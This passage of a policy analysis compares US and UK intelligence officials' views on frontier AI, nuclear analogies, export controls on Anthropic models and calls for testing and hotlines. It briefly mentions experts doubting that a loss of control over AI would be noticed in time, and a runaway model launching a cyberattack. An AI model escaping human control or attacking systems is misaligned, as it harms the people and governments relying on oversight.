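| Foreign experts | Easier visas | Cut off from Anthropic's models for 18 days |
| Caution | Safety rules help agencies move faster | Delay is a bigger risk than mistakes |
| China | Compete, but keep talking about the risks | In Ratcliffe's speech, a priority for the CIA |

Sullivan and Ratcliffe disagree most about caution. Sullivan argued that officials who are unsure whether a system is safe will be slow to use it, so good rules speed adoption. He cited the early railways, where safety standards let trains run faster. Ratcliffe treats caution mostly as a source of delay for an agency, although he promises to correct mistakes along the way. Sullivan's argument is attractive but easier to make about trains, because engineers knew what a safe track looked like, and nobody can yet certify a frontier model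 in that way. Ratcliffe's point is that an agency that waited for an equivalent standard might wait for years.

Sullivan also gave allies and rivals a larger role. He noted that more than 50 countries had endorsed an American declaration on military AI, that China had co-sponsored a UN resolution on AI, and that American and Chinese experts had met in Geneva that May to discuss the risks. In the same passage he accused China of using AI for repression and misinformation, and he did not present the cooperation as a sign of trust.

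The idea of controlling models as well as chips also predated 2026. Sullivan said that a new approach to the global spread of AI was coming, and in January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that limited chip exports to most countries and required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. In June 2026 it imposed a control on two of Anthropic's models. This control was narrower than the Biden rule because it applied to only one company, but harsher because it made no exception for close allies. Both administrations wanted to use AI quickly and keep adversaries from stealing it. The abruptness of the June order was new, as was an intelligence chief's willingness to compare the models to nuclear weapons.

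### Disagreement among officials and practitioners

Officials disagreed in public more about how to handle the models than about how to describe them. The White House and the Pentagon disagreed over Anthropic. Members of Congress from both parties questioned the June 12 order. Kessler admitted that there had been no interagency review, so officials outside Commerce may have had little chance to object before it acted. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wanted Fable 5 back on general release almost as soon as it was withdrawn. None of these people is on record as disputing Ratcliffe's comparison.

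National-security professionals were more worried about AI than Ratcliffe's speech suggests. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 of them for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. A majority estimated the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI to be at or above the level they would accept. Respondents leaned towards caution when weighing speed against safety, and would not have prioritised general-purpose, highly autonomous systems.

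The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey. People who agree to answer questions about AI catastrophe may also be more concerned about it than their colleagues. The results therefore do not show what the government as a whole believes, but they do make it less likely that everyone in Ratcliffe's field sees risk, as he does, mainly as something to accept.

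The survey's foreword, by the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, recalls that in 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton had to consider the odds that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. In that story the danger comes from the weapon's own builders, and winning the race would not have protected anyone. Ratcliffe's comparison, as he later explained it, is instead about the advantage that goes to the winner.

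Shanahan and Reiner add that practitioners agree the government lacks the capacity to test AI systems independently. If so, early access will achieve less than promised, because officials could spend their 30 days relying on the company's account of its own model. Shanahan and Reiner also report that experts disagree about whether anyone would notice a loss of control in time to act.

### What he said in December

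Reports that Ratcliffe returned to the comparison while speaking about China are based on his December 5 interview with Baier. Enikos reports that he repeated it, but the body of its article gives the exact phrase only in its account of the June speech, so he may have made the same point in slightly different words.

The meaning became clearer but does not seem to have changed. The director's explanation, that nuclear weapons had given the United States a lasting advantage, fits the argument he had been making since 2025. His claim that whoever wins today's technology race will lead tomorrow's world is nearly the sentence he gave the Senate in January 2025, when he said "dominate" instead of "lead". Enikos' headline also uses "dominate", so it may be closer to his usual wording than to what he said in 2026. The main difference is that in 2025 he described the claim as something America's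 adversaries understood, while in 2026 he asserted it himself.

This continuity makes the arms-race reading the best account of Ratcliffe's own view, though it does not exclude the others. Enikos, citing the Associated Press, reports that Ratcliffe also spoke about the dangers of rapid development and about AI's potential to help with serious global problems, and insisted that final decisions should stay with people. In June he had said something similar about human judgement.

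Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, drew a different lesson that weekend. She warned of "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption ahead" and called for a global agreement on AI (CBS News, *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*, 2026). At the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar, she asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent testers examine their models before release, and she wanted crisis hotlines with China (Lin, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*, 2026).

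The hotline is also a nuclear precedent. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, because each feared that the other might misread an accident or a rumour as an attack. A cyberattack by a runaway model could cause the same confusion, and a hotline would be useful even between competing governments. Independent testing would be harder for them to accept, because outsiders would examine the technology that each hopes will put it ahead. When Baier asked which rival leader he trusted least, Ratcliffe replied, "I verify all of our adversaries. I don't trust any of them." He was talking about whether foreign leaders tell the truth, but any agreement on AI would have to satisfy officials who think that way.
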